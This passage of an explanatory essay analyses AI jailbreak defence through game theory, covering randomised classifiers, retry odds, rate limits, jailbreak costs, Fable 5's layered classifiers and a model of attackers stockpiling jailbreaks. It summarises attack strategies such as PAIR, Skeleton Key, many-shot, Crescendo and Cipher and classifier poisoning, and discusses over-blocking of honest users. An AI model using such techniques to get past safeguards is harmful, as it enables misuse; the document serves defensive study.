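That conclusion depends on the model's rule that a defender who moves first must commit to a pure strategy. She can announce "defended" or "undefended", but not a set of probabilities. If she could announce that she uses the undefended model with probability 21.53 percent for each image, the attacker would know her whole policy but could not exploit it, because he would still get 36.07 percent with either surrogate.

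The same game gives a different error rate for each kind of disclosure:

| What the attacker knows before he attacks | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Neither the policy nor the draw, and both sides play the equilibrium | 36.07% |
| The policy (21.53% undefended), but not the draw | 36.07% |
| That the defender always uses a defended model | 36.41% |
| The policy (21.53% undefended) and every draw | 41.09% |

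The last figure assumes that the defender keeps randomising while the attacker sees each draw and matches his attack to it. He then gets 58.16 percent about a fifth of the time and 36.41 percent otherwise. A defender who expected her draws to leak would stop randomising and accept 36.41 percent.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees the same for any zero-sum game with finitely many options. A player can announce her best mixed strategy without losing anything, as long as the draw stays hidden. The defender therefore loses the 0.34 points by giving up randomisation. Fenaux and colleagues come close to saying this when they note that a transparent defender who sticks to a pure strategy forfeits her other options.

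*A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) describes ARMOR, a system that Los Angeles International Airport introduced in 2007 to schedule checkpoints at random on the roads into the airport. Someone who watches long enough can estimate how often each road has a checkpoint, but he still doesn't know where tomorrow's will be. A developer who publishes test results for several possible defences is in a similar position to the airport, as long as she doesn't reveal which defence will handle the next input.

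Hiding the policy can still help against an attacker who guesses wrong. If he assumes that a defended ImageNet model is undefended and picks his surrogate accordingly, the error rate is 30.01 percent instead of 36.41 percent. But a defender can't rely on this mistake. With VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, both players do best by choosing defended models, so a competent attacker would guess correctly without being told.

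### What the payoffs count

The 0.34 points also depend on what counts as a loss. The payoffs in the ImageNet game include errors that the models make without any attack, and undefended models make fewer of these. Their average error rate on unaltered images is 24.22 percent, against 28.34 percent for defended models. If those baseline errors are subtracted, only the damage done by the attack remains:

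| | Attacker uses an undefended surrogate | Attacker uses a defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Defender deploys an undefended model | 33.94 | 10.62 |
| Defender deploys a defended model | 1.67 | 8.07 |

The defended model now does better against both surrogates, so the defender should always use it and loses nothing by disclosing that she does. Subtracting the baseline errors in all 18 games eliminates the loss from disclosure in seven of the 11 cases that had one. In the other four, the largest loss falls from 1.04 to 0.27 points, and the rest are about 0.04 or less. In the game where the attacker also chooses the attack, the loss disappears on both datasets.

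This doesn't make the original payoffs wrong, because a defender cares about every error, including those that no attacker caused. But if accuracy on unaltered images matters, the game should include some, and in this one the attacker alters every image. If he altered only half of them, revealing a fixed choice would lower overall accuracy by 0.61 points instead of 0.34. If he altered fewer than about 16 percent, a defender who had to announce one model would do better to announce the undefended one.

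*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) builds this trade-off into the game by letting the attacker decide whether to attack. Both players randomise only when the attack success rate just covers the attacker's costs and the difference in accuracy between the defender's two classifiers just offsets their difference in cost.

The differences are also small compared with the likely measurement error. An error rate near 36 percent, measured for one model on the 5,000 ImageNet pictures used here, has a standard error of about 0.7 points, although comparisons on the same pictures are more precise. Few operators are likely to handle a fifth of their traffic with an undefended model to gain a third of a point. The finding that matching surrogates work better is much firmer, because the gaps there are often several points or more.

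### Mixed equilibria between classifiers and attacks

Each player in the ImageNet game has two options, but a real defender can choose among infinitely many classifiers and a real attacker among infinitely many changes to each image. The minimax theorem for finite games therefore doesn't apply directly to the real game.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied this larger game for tasks with two classes. Without a penalty for attacking, the attacker loses nothing by pushing every input towards the decision boundary, even when this can't change the answer, and the game can settle into a trivial equilibrium. They therefore added a small penalty, either for each input the attacker changes or for how far the attacker moves it. They proved that no pure equilibrium then exists.

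The reason is a cycle like the ones in the payoff tables. An attacker whose changes reduce his payoff alters only inputs close enough to the boundary to cross it. Once he has moved them, the strip they came from contains only inputs of the other class. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip, which gives the attacker a new boundary to attack.

Pinot and colleagues proposed pairing any classifier with a second one trained to resist the best attack on the first. The defender chooses between the two at random for each input, usually picking the original. Attacks that fool one tend to fail on the other. They proved that, with suitable probabilities, this mixture has a lower worst-case loss than the original classifier, even if the attacker knows the probabilities. The proof assumes that the attacker is subject to the penalty and doesn't randomise, and that both sides find their exact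 best replies.

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) dropped the penalty and let both players randomise. They begin with a small example in which inputs lie on a line. Half are at 0 and belong to class A. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, and these belong to class B. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that assigns class B to everything left of −0.5 and one that assigns it to everything right of +0.5.

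The attacker can make every answer wrong against either classifier alone. The left-hand classifier, for example, already misclassifies the inputs at +1. The attacker moves those at −1 to 0, where the classifier calls them A, and those at 0 to −1, where it calls them B. If the defender chooses between the classifiers by coin toss, the attacker has to guess which way to move the inputs at 0. He guesses correctly half the time, so the error rate falls from 100 to 75 percent. The attacker must also choose at random, because if he always moved those inputs to the right, the defender could use the left-hand classifier and cut the error rate to 50 percent.

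Meunier and colleagues proved that something similar holds in general. Write μ for the defender's random choice of classifier θ, and Q for the distribution of inputs after the attack. Then

inf_μ max_Q E[L(θ, x, y)] = max_Q inf_μ E[L(θ, x, y)],

where inf means the lowest value that the defender can reach or get arbitrarily close to. On the left, she announces her probabilities and the attacker replies. On the right, the attacker commits first, without seeing the classifier. With pure strategies, moving first could cost the defender a great deal. With mixed strategies, it costs nothing.

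The theorem assumes a zero-sum game, a bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, and an attacker who can move each input only a fixed distance and never sees the draw. Without further conditions on the set of classifiers, it guarantees only that the players can get as close to an equilibrium as they like. It also doesn't guarantee a low error rate, and the rate in the example is still 75 percent.

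Finding a good mixture is harder than proving that one exists. Even the attacker's best reply is usually intractable to compute. On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of neural networks that were a little over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. Training a mixture of two took about four times as long as training one network, and the researchers were cautious about drawing firm conclusions.

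Another approach makes the game finite again. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues fill a payoff table with known attacks and defences and solve the game by linear programming. This is fast, but the resulting probabilities are optimal only against the attacks in the table, so they don't account for attacks invented later.

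### Attacks that work whatever the draw

Pinot and colleagues reported a much larger gain than Meunier and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10, their mixture kept 55 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 42 percent for a single adversarially trained network. Their adaptive attack took the mixture's probabilities into account, but it turned out to be weak.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) found that the attack was flawed because it followed the average of the two networks' losses, which can lead in a direction that fools neither network. Suppose an image lies 0.9 from each network's decision boundary, the boundaries are at right angles, and the attacker can move the image by 1. A full step towards either boundary crosses it and fools that network. A step in the average direction gets only 0.71 closer to each boundary and crosses neither. A tester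 who follows the average therefore concludes that the image is safe.

Their own attack takes the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change to the input if it doesn't raise the mixture's average accuracy. Under this attack, the mixture did worse than a single adversarially trained network. This result undercuts Pinot and colleagues' experiment but needn't contradict their theorem, which concerns a penalised attacker and exact best replies. Dbouk and Shanbhag later proved, in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), that a random mixture is never less robust than its least robust member, which is a modest guarantee if one member is weak.

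A mixture also fails if one attack works on all its members. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each image to a random size and added random padding before classifying it. Combined with an adversarially trained model, this defence came second among 107 teams in a 2017 contest. Its designers tested it against attacks prepared for a small set of fixed sizes and paddings, and dismissed a stronger attack, prepared against many more, as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried out the stronger attack a few months later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They optimised each adversarial example over the whole range of random transformations, and got past the defence without knowing which transformation it would use.

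A random mixture of classifiers can beat its best member only if there are inputs on which the attacker can fool some of the members but not all of them at once. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when this effect is large enough to help. They also proved that for any random classifier on a two-class task, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack. If the random classifier is a mixture, a weighted vote of its members is one such deterministic classifier.

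The example with points on a line shows how both results can be true. Suppose that the defender assigns class B only when both classifiers do. They never agree on B, so she assigns class A to everything, and the error rate under attack is 50 percent, compared with 75 percent for the coin toss. The coin toss was her best option only while she had to use one classifier at a time. But the vote is worse when nobody attacks, because its error rate is still 50 percent, while the coin toss's falls to 25 percent.

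A defender can also remove the secret by making the random choices in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a majority vote over enough fixed draws gives a deterministic classifier whose loss under attack is closely related to that of the random one. However, Dbouk and Shanbhag constructed a case in which adding the scores of two classifiers produced a combination less robust than either.

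Most of the theory covers tasks with two classes, as Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) note in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*. Screening messages is such a task, because each message is either blocked or let through. A vote has to run every member on every input, whereas a random mixture runs only one. The developer with two perfect screens tosses a coin only because she can't run both on every message, which would stop both attacks.

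## Repeated attempts, costs and attacks held back

Choosing between two perfect screens by coin toss limits the attacker to a 50 percent success rate, but only for a single message. If he can send the same message twice, at least one copy gets through 75 percent of the time, and with ten copies this rises to 99.9 percent. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one answer, however many refusals come before it.

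### One success is enough

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. That chance passes 50 percent at 69 attempts and 95 percent at 299. A defence that stops 99 percent of attempts is therefore weak unless something limits the number of attempts or makes each one expensive.

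Real attempts are rarely independent. In CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, making 25 attempts per task instead of one raised the average success rate only from 57 to 80 percent. Independent attempts with a 57 percent chance of success would almost never fail 25 times in a row. The tasks probably differed in difficulty, so retries soon succeeded on the easy ones and did little on the hard ones. In the extreme case, where 1 percent of requests always get through and the rest never do, the average success rate is still 1 percent after a hundred retries of the same request. Whenever p varies between targets, using its average in the formula overstates what retrying achieves.

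The formula can also understate it, because attackers learn. An estimate of p from early attempts at the attack that eventually broke Data Sentinel would have been far too low.

### Randomness and the persistent attacker

A deterministic classifier gives the same input the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an input. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that randomised defences lose this protection. They call this weakness the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

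Let c(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier labels input x correctly. If the attacker submits x N times and the classifier makes a new random draw each time, it is right every time with probability c(x)^N. If the defender instead makes one draw in advance and reuses it for every input, the chance of a correct label before the draw is still c(x), but resubmitting x always gives the same answer. Averaged over all inputs, the accuracy of this fixed version stays at E[c(x)], while that of the randomised version falls to E[c(x)^N]. If c(x) is 0.9 for every input, ten submissions reduce the randomised version's accuracy from 90 to 35 percent.

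Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. The fixed version used the same noise patterns every time. The attacker resubmitted ordinary CIFAR-10 test images until the classifier made a mistake. The randomised version ended up less accurate than the fixed one for every number of copies they tried, including the 100 that the defence's designers had used. More copies make the vote more stable, so resubmitting an image is less likely to produce a mistake.

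Lucas and colleagues also asked whether the randomness helped against an attacker who knows the model's parameters and optimises his changes. In two of three published defences, holding it fixed made almost no difference. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove both the noise and any adversarial change. Its accuracy under attack was 88 percent in the original version, 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern and 83 percent when it alternated between two. They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning step. The 21-point drop with one fixed pattern is still large, though, and it isn't clear whether the random noise made the model harder to fool or only made this particular attack less efficient.

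Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee that no small change to the input will alter the answer, but the guarantee no longer holds if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it in advance. A deterministic defence is easier to test, however, because a tester can check a grid of points around an image by brute force. Lucas and colleagues did this for a defence that hides useful gradients. Of the images that some method had shown to be vulnerable, a single run of projected gradient descent found 63 percent and the grid search found 95 percent.

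The Nag Factor applies to an attacker who repeats one input. In the game with two perfect screens, an attacker who can switch between encoding and role-play is certain to beat a fixed screen by his second attempt, even if he doesn't know which screen it is. If a coin toss picks the screen for each attempt, he succeeds within two attempts only 75 percent of the time, so a hidden draw can still help against someone who varies his attacks. A developer could tie the draw to the text of the message, so that identical messages always meet the same screen. Repeating a message exactly would then gain the attacker nothing, but each rewording would get a new draw.

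### Raising the price of an attempt

Lucas and colleagues assume that attempts are cheap and carry no risk. Developers who host their own models can change both.

A rate limit slows the attacker down without lowering his chance per attempt. With 20 attempts a day, a hundred attempts take five days instead of a few minutes, which gives the developer time to notice. Banning accounts goes further because it can end the series. Suppose each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b. The attacker gets a success before a ban with probability

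p / (p + (1 − p)b).

If p is 1 percent and b is 10 percent, the attacker has about a 9 percent chance of success per account, compared with near certainty if he could retry forever. He needs eight accounts for a better than even chance. The effect of a ban therefore depends on how easily he can get new accounts. It does little where anyone can open a free one in a minute, and much more where the developer checks identities.

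Monitoring can change p itself, since p may drop to zero for everyone using an attack if staff find it in the logs and patch it. None of these measures works on a model that the attacker runs on his own computer, where he can make unlimited attempts unseen.

If each attempt costs the attacker k and independently succeeds with probability p, he spends k/p on average to succeed once, so the attack is worthwhile only if success is worth more than k/p. Partial defences can therefore matter because they raise this expected cost. In the contest described earlier, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one model from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. An attacker with those odds would need an average of 250 attempts instead of 9.

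Finding a reliable jailbreak is often the larger part of an attacker's effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this effort in hours of expert work. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours that Davies described comes from two tests, six months apart, of safeguards against biological misuse. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first tester only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness, while the second had to invent a new universal jailbreak. AISI has since tested safeguards against cyber misuse in newer models.

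| Model | Kind of misuse | Result of AISI's testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | Biological | Universal jailbreak in 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model, six months later | Biological | Universal jailbreak in over 7 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Cyber | Universal jailbreak in 6 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Universal jailbreaks in every round, some within hours |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Cyber | Progress towards one in a brief test |

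The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, the GPT-5.6 entry from OpenAI's safety documentation as summarised by the security firm Penligent, and the Fable 5 entry from Anthropic's launch announcement. The rows don't form a single trend because, according to AISI, the same model can take far longer to break for biological misuse than for other kinds, and some recent models still fall to basic, widely available jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work each developer puts into its defences.

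*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's researchers built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and ran it on four models under identical conditions. For xAI's Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and one for cyber alone cost $24. A universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The toolkit found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

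The last figure is the cost only for an unskilled attacker using one toolkit. AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6 within hours, and FAR.AI found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. The gap between models is more informative, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 therefore do little to stop a project that Grok 4.5 can help with. They matter most for tasks that only the strongest models can do.

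### Honest users pay too

The game between developer and attacker is not zero-sum, because refusing an honest user harms the developer without benefiting the attacker. If it were zero-sum, the developer's best policy would be to refuse every message, as it is in Han and Zhu's model.

Because attackers are rare, making a safeguard stricter can block many more honest requests for each extra attack it stops. In an example with invented numbers, a classifier screens a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, so it blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,999 honest ones. If the developer makes it stricter, so that it catches 99 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent, it blocks four more malicious requests and about 40,000 more honest ones. The change is worthwhile only if preventing one misuse matters more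 than wrongly blocking about 10,000 honest requests. That may be true of a biological weapon but is unlikely to be true of a crude phishing email.

Moving second never hurts a player in a zero-sum game, but when attackers have costs of their own, a defender may gain by moving first and letting the attacker see her move. If he knows that she monitors traffic and bans accounts, he may decide that an attempt isn't worth the expense.

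Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows how one developer handled these trade-offs. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards to a small group of approved organisations. Fable 5 is open to the public, with several layers of defence:

- **Training.** The model itself learns to decline dangerous requests.
- **Classifiers.** Separate systems look for requests and answers about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its outputs.
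- **Monitoring.** Anthropic analyses past traffic for patterns of misuse, and keeps all traffic for 30 days for this purpose.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch). An honest user who triggers the classifier still gets a useful answer, so each false alarm does less harm and Anthropic can tolerate more of them. An attacker gets only what he could have had from the weaker model. Anthropic's system card, the safety document published with the model, reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks with the classifiers on.

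The classifiers have a wide safety margin: they are deliberately set to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this also helps against jailbreaks. An attacker who slightly disguises a request may get past the classifier, but he is likely to unlock something within the margin, such as routine work on software flaws. The margin has a similar purpose to the limit ε in adversarial training. In both cases, the defender tries to be right about the input she sees and about everything that a modest change could turn it into.

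The aim of this, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, is to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch the rest through monitoring. Anthropic doesn't claim that it makes jailbreaks impossible. Narrow jailbreaks are less useful to an attacker because serious attacks have many steps. An attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each of five steps, with an even chance of finding each one, will find all five about 3 percent of the time. Making jailbreaks expensive to produce helps because every hour spent probing the model produces traffic that someone may notice. Storing that traffic also helps, because an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests may be visible only in hindsight.

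Anthropic's own evidence for the design is encouraging but limited. In a static test, an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none. A more demanding test gave an automated attacker 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and let it rewind the conversation whenever the classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than earlier public models did, although the tasks were mostly simple.

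The drawbacks are clearer. Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but they affected some users far more than others. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, gives a fallback rate of 100 percent on a benchmark called ProgramBench. Several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because the weaker model kept answering in its place, and some withheld their private test questions because of the 30-day retention rule. Anthropic acknowledges that the rule has lost it goodwill with customers.

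Biologists were the worst affected, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The alternative was delaying the whole model by weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85 percent in the company's testing, mainly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

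After a reported bypass led to a brief suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. An attacker can therefore make a model less useful to honest users even after his jailbreak has stopped working.

### Saving a jailbreak for a stronger model

If using a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to find and patch it, an attacker may prefer to save it until a more capable model makes it more valuable. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a small model of this choice.

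The attacker has one working jailbreak and will use it after a delay of d months. Its half-life is h months, so the chance that it still works after the delay is 2^(−d/h). It may stop working because the developer improves the classifiers, because someone else reports it, or because it fails on newer models. Meanwhile, the capability of the best models doubles every t months. The post assumes that each doubling adds one unit to the value of misuse, so that a jailbreak worth $100 today is worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting, relative to immediate use, is

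U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t).

To find the best delay, differentiate with respect to d:

U′(d) = 2^(−d/h) × [1/t − (ln 2/h)(1 + d/t)].

The first factor is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket, which falls steadily as d grows. Setting the bracket to zero gives 1 + d/t = h/(t ln 2), and therefore

d* = h/ln 2 − t.

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The post takes t to be 4.3 months, based on how fast the research organisation METR finds that AI systems are progressing to longer tasks. The formulas then give these results:

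| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works | Expected value, relative to immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3 months | About a day | 99.4% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

Faster patching brings the attack forward, by about 1.4 months (1/ln 2) for each month the developer takes off the half-life. Once the half-life is below t ln 2, about three months, the attacker does best to strike immediately. A developer who improves her patching may therefore see more attacks for a while.

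Faster patching is still worthwhile, even though it leads the attacker to act sooner. For any given delay, a shorter half-life lowers the chance that the jailbreak still works, so the attacker's best expected value cannot rise. If the half-life drops from six months to two, he attacks 4.4 months earlier, with a weaker model, and expects to gain less. The developer also gets to study the attack sooner. The exception would be an early attack that does harm society could have prepared for in those months.

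### How much depends on the assumptions

How long the attacker should wait depends heavily on the assumption that value grows linearly. If the value of misuse instead doubles whenever capability does, then U(d) = 2^(d/t − d/h), which has no peak. The attacker should wait indefinitely if the half-life is longer than the doubling time and attack immediately if it is shorter. If the value stops growing after one doubling, he never waits longer than 4.3 months, even with a half-life of a year. The post acknowledges that the true curve could bend either way. For some crimes it may be closer to a step, because a model is worth almost nothing to the attacker until it can complete the attack, and then it is worth a great deal. METR's measure tracks the length of tasks a model can complete, which needn't match the profit from any of them.

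The incentive to wait is also weak when the half-life is short. With a half-life of six months, the best delay is 4.4 months, and waiting raises the expected value by only about a fifth. If the attacker also has an even chance each year of being arrested or losing interest, the effective half-life drops to four months and the best delay to 1.5 months.

The post treats use as a single event, although an attacker could use a jailbreak sparingly now and still use it later. Waiting makes sense only if using the jailbreak risks getting it patched. Where developers ignore known attacks, an attacker loses nothing by using his openly, and the post notes that new models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. Attackers should therefore hold back jailbreaks most often against the best-monitored models.

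If several groups have found the same jailbreak, how long it keeps working for each depends on what the others do. As long as they all hold back, it lasts, and each has a reason to keep waiting. If each expects the others to use it soon, it has little future value, and each does better to use it now. Either pattern could sustain itself, much as depositors leave their money in a bank until they expect others to withdraw.

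It is uncertain whether real attackers are this strategic. The post's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as groups do with software exploits, but offers no direct evidence. Some attackers clearly don't wait. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in their operations. Others want recognition more than profit. SecurityWeek covered an AI researcher who publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the claim because the classifiers guarding against the most serious risks were still working. A criminal who needs income and a researcher who wants to be first both have reasons to act at once. An intelligence agency fits the model better, but its stockpile would be the hardest to observe.

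### What observed attacks leave out

Suppose ten groups each have a working jailbreak, and two use theirs while eight wait. The developer sees two attacks, patches both and may conclude that her safeguards are nearly sound. If four of the saved jailbreaks still work when a stronger model comes out, she may face four new attacks at once. A low rate of observed attacks can mean that attacks are hard to find or that their owners are saving them, and the developer can't tell which from the rate alone.

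The attacks that appear are also an unrepresentative sample, because they come disproportionately from people who expect their jailbreak to stop working soon or who gain more from using it today than from waiting. The post adds that many capable groups may not have started looking, because current models aren't yet useful enough to them. In that case no stockpile exists, but past attack rates still poorly predict what will happen when a stronger model arrives.

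Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, are open to the same bias. To persuade a purely self-interested attacker to report a jailbreak, the payment has to exceed the value to him of waiting to use it. With a half-life of 12 months, that is almost twice what he could gain by using it today. People who would never misuse a jailbreak will accept much less, so a bounty mostly measures what those people can find.

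Professional testers who must report everything they find have no reason to hold attacks back, so the hours of expert effort AISI needs to break a safeguard are a better guide to its strength than the number of attacks seen in use. Before Fable 5's launch, outside bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on its safeguards without producing a universal jailbreak, while AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. The difference may be due to skill or access rather than to anyone holding back.

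## Publishing attacks that succeeded

When testers report a jailbreak, someone has to decide how much of it to publish. Even unskilled attackers can copy a published jailbreak, and skilled ones can write variations of it. The developer can train a classifier on it or keep it as a test case for later versions. Publication also warns customers that the product is less safe than they thought.

A ready-made attack takes almost no effort to use. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) follows prompts that people shared and voted on through a site called Jailbreak Chat during 2023. It includes only prompts with a blank for the user's own request, so using one means little more than filling in the blank. Over the year, prompts became popular and were replaced by others in turn. The study assumes that novices use whichever well-known jailbreak works, while experienced users follow the latest ones. This is plausible,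 but the votes show only which prompts people liked, not how they used them.

Defenders reuse attacks too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses a test set of 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, testers at the UK and US government institutes, and published papers. Each is a template that turns a request into an attack without using a language model.

A working attack also helps a developer check a repair. *PatchBench* (2026) pairs each prompt with a harmful answer that a particular model gave, and excludes vague and borderline cases. After adjusting the model's internal signals to suppress that answer, a developer can check that the model no longer gives it and still answers harmless requests resembling the prompt.

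### The prompt, the method and the bare fact

A publisher can print the full prompt, describe the method, or say only that an attack exists.

| Level of detail | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | A tool that works at once on any unpatched model | An exact test case and a training example |
| Method | A pattern that he has to turn into prompts himself | Enough to generate her own examples, if she reproduces it correctly |
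| Bare fact | Evidence that a search is worth his time | A reason to investigate |

Turning a published attack into working code is getting easier. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes software that does this from the attack's paper. On average, 82.5 percent of the code for each attack comes from a shared framework, so adding another attack takes little work.

A published attack can still be less effective when other researchers try it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) built a test from published jailbreaks and sometimes couldn't reproduce the success rates in the original papers. Some of the attacks were several years old, and newer models may resist them better. Others worked mainly on the model they had been tuned for. The original papers also used different definitions of success.

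The news that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 gave attackers no technique, but an attacker who knows that a jailbreak exists is less likely to give up early.

MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, publishes an overall grade for each model and the broad categories of attack that worked best across all the models combined. Only authorised reviewers can see the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. Because nobody can take back a published result, Maple and colleagues judged each release by the worst harm it could realistically cause.

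### One example and a thousand variants

Attackers publicly broke Circuit Breakers, then one of the strongest defences, within hours of its release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) later studied how much a developer can learn from a single working attack in *Rapid Response*. They tried to block whole families of jailbreaks soon after seeing one member of each, rather than build a defence that stops everything.

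The researchers attacked three models, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind Llama Guard 2, a safeguard classifier that checks incoming requests. They used six attack strategies and prepared a variant of each that the defences would not be exposed to in advance.

| Strategy | How it works | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model rewords the request until the target complies | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
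| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or a piece of code to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to give warnings instead of refusing | Also asks it to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in a simple code | Uses Morse code |

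The developer in this experiment sees one or more successful attacks of each kind. She gives an example to a language model, which writes new prompts that follow the same strategy but ask for different harmful things. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation, and generated 1,000 such prompts per strategy. They then compared five ways to use them, together with a stock of harmless messages:

- **Guard fine-tuning** retrains the safeguard classifier on them.
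- **Regex** has a language model write text patterns that match the attacks, and blocks any message that fits one.
- **Embedding** trains a much simpler classifier on numerical summaries of each message's meaning.
- **Guard few-shot** leaves the safeguard classifier as it is, but shows it the five most similar known attacks whenever a message arrives.
- **Defense prompt** adds a reminder of the model's principles to the user's message.

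With one example per strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on the unseen variants. The other four defences did worse. Regex came closest on new attacks of the same kind, cutting the rate by a factor of more than 15 from one example, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants.

Most of the benefit came from proliferation, which means generating new prompts from the observed examples. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier only on repeated copies of those examples, attacks from the two test sets combined still succeeded about 12 percent of the time. With 1,000 generated prompts per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3 percent. Using a stronger language model to write the prompts also helped, but less consistently. A developer with the computing power to generate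 many variants of a published attack therefore gains far more from it than one who only adds it to a blocklist.

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless messages, and guard fine-tuning had the smallest effect. Its true effect is probably larger than measured, because the harmless messages for training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly have adapted to that collection. Anthropic's patch to Fable 5 did flag more harmless requests.

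The experiment also assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, but not in time to stop it. At least one attack has to succeed, and somebody has to notice, before the defence can improve. This is tolerable if misuse takes many exchanges and the early ones do little damage, but much less so if a single answer can cause great harm. Peng and colleagues don't recommend relying on rapid response alone in that case.

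Nobody in the study tried to get past the retrained classifier. The unseen variants simulate attackers who modify an old strategy, but the researchers chose them in advance, so the test was static. Nasr and colleagues later used adaptive attacks to break other defences trained on known attacks.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it applies to its more dangerous models, now use this method of retraining a classifier on reported jailbreaks. The paper also shows that an attacker can corrupt the retrained classifier by submitting specially prepared jailbreaks. A developer who learns from reported attacks therefore has to treat the reports as untrusted.

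### How a published list wears out

Publishing a list of attacks lets every developer train against it. Scores then rise, even if attacks that aren't on the list still work.

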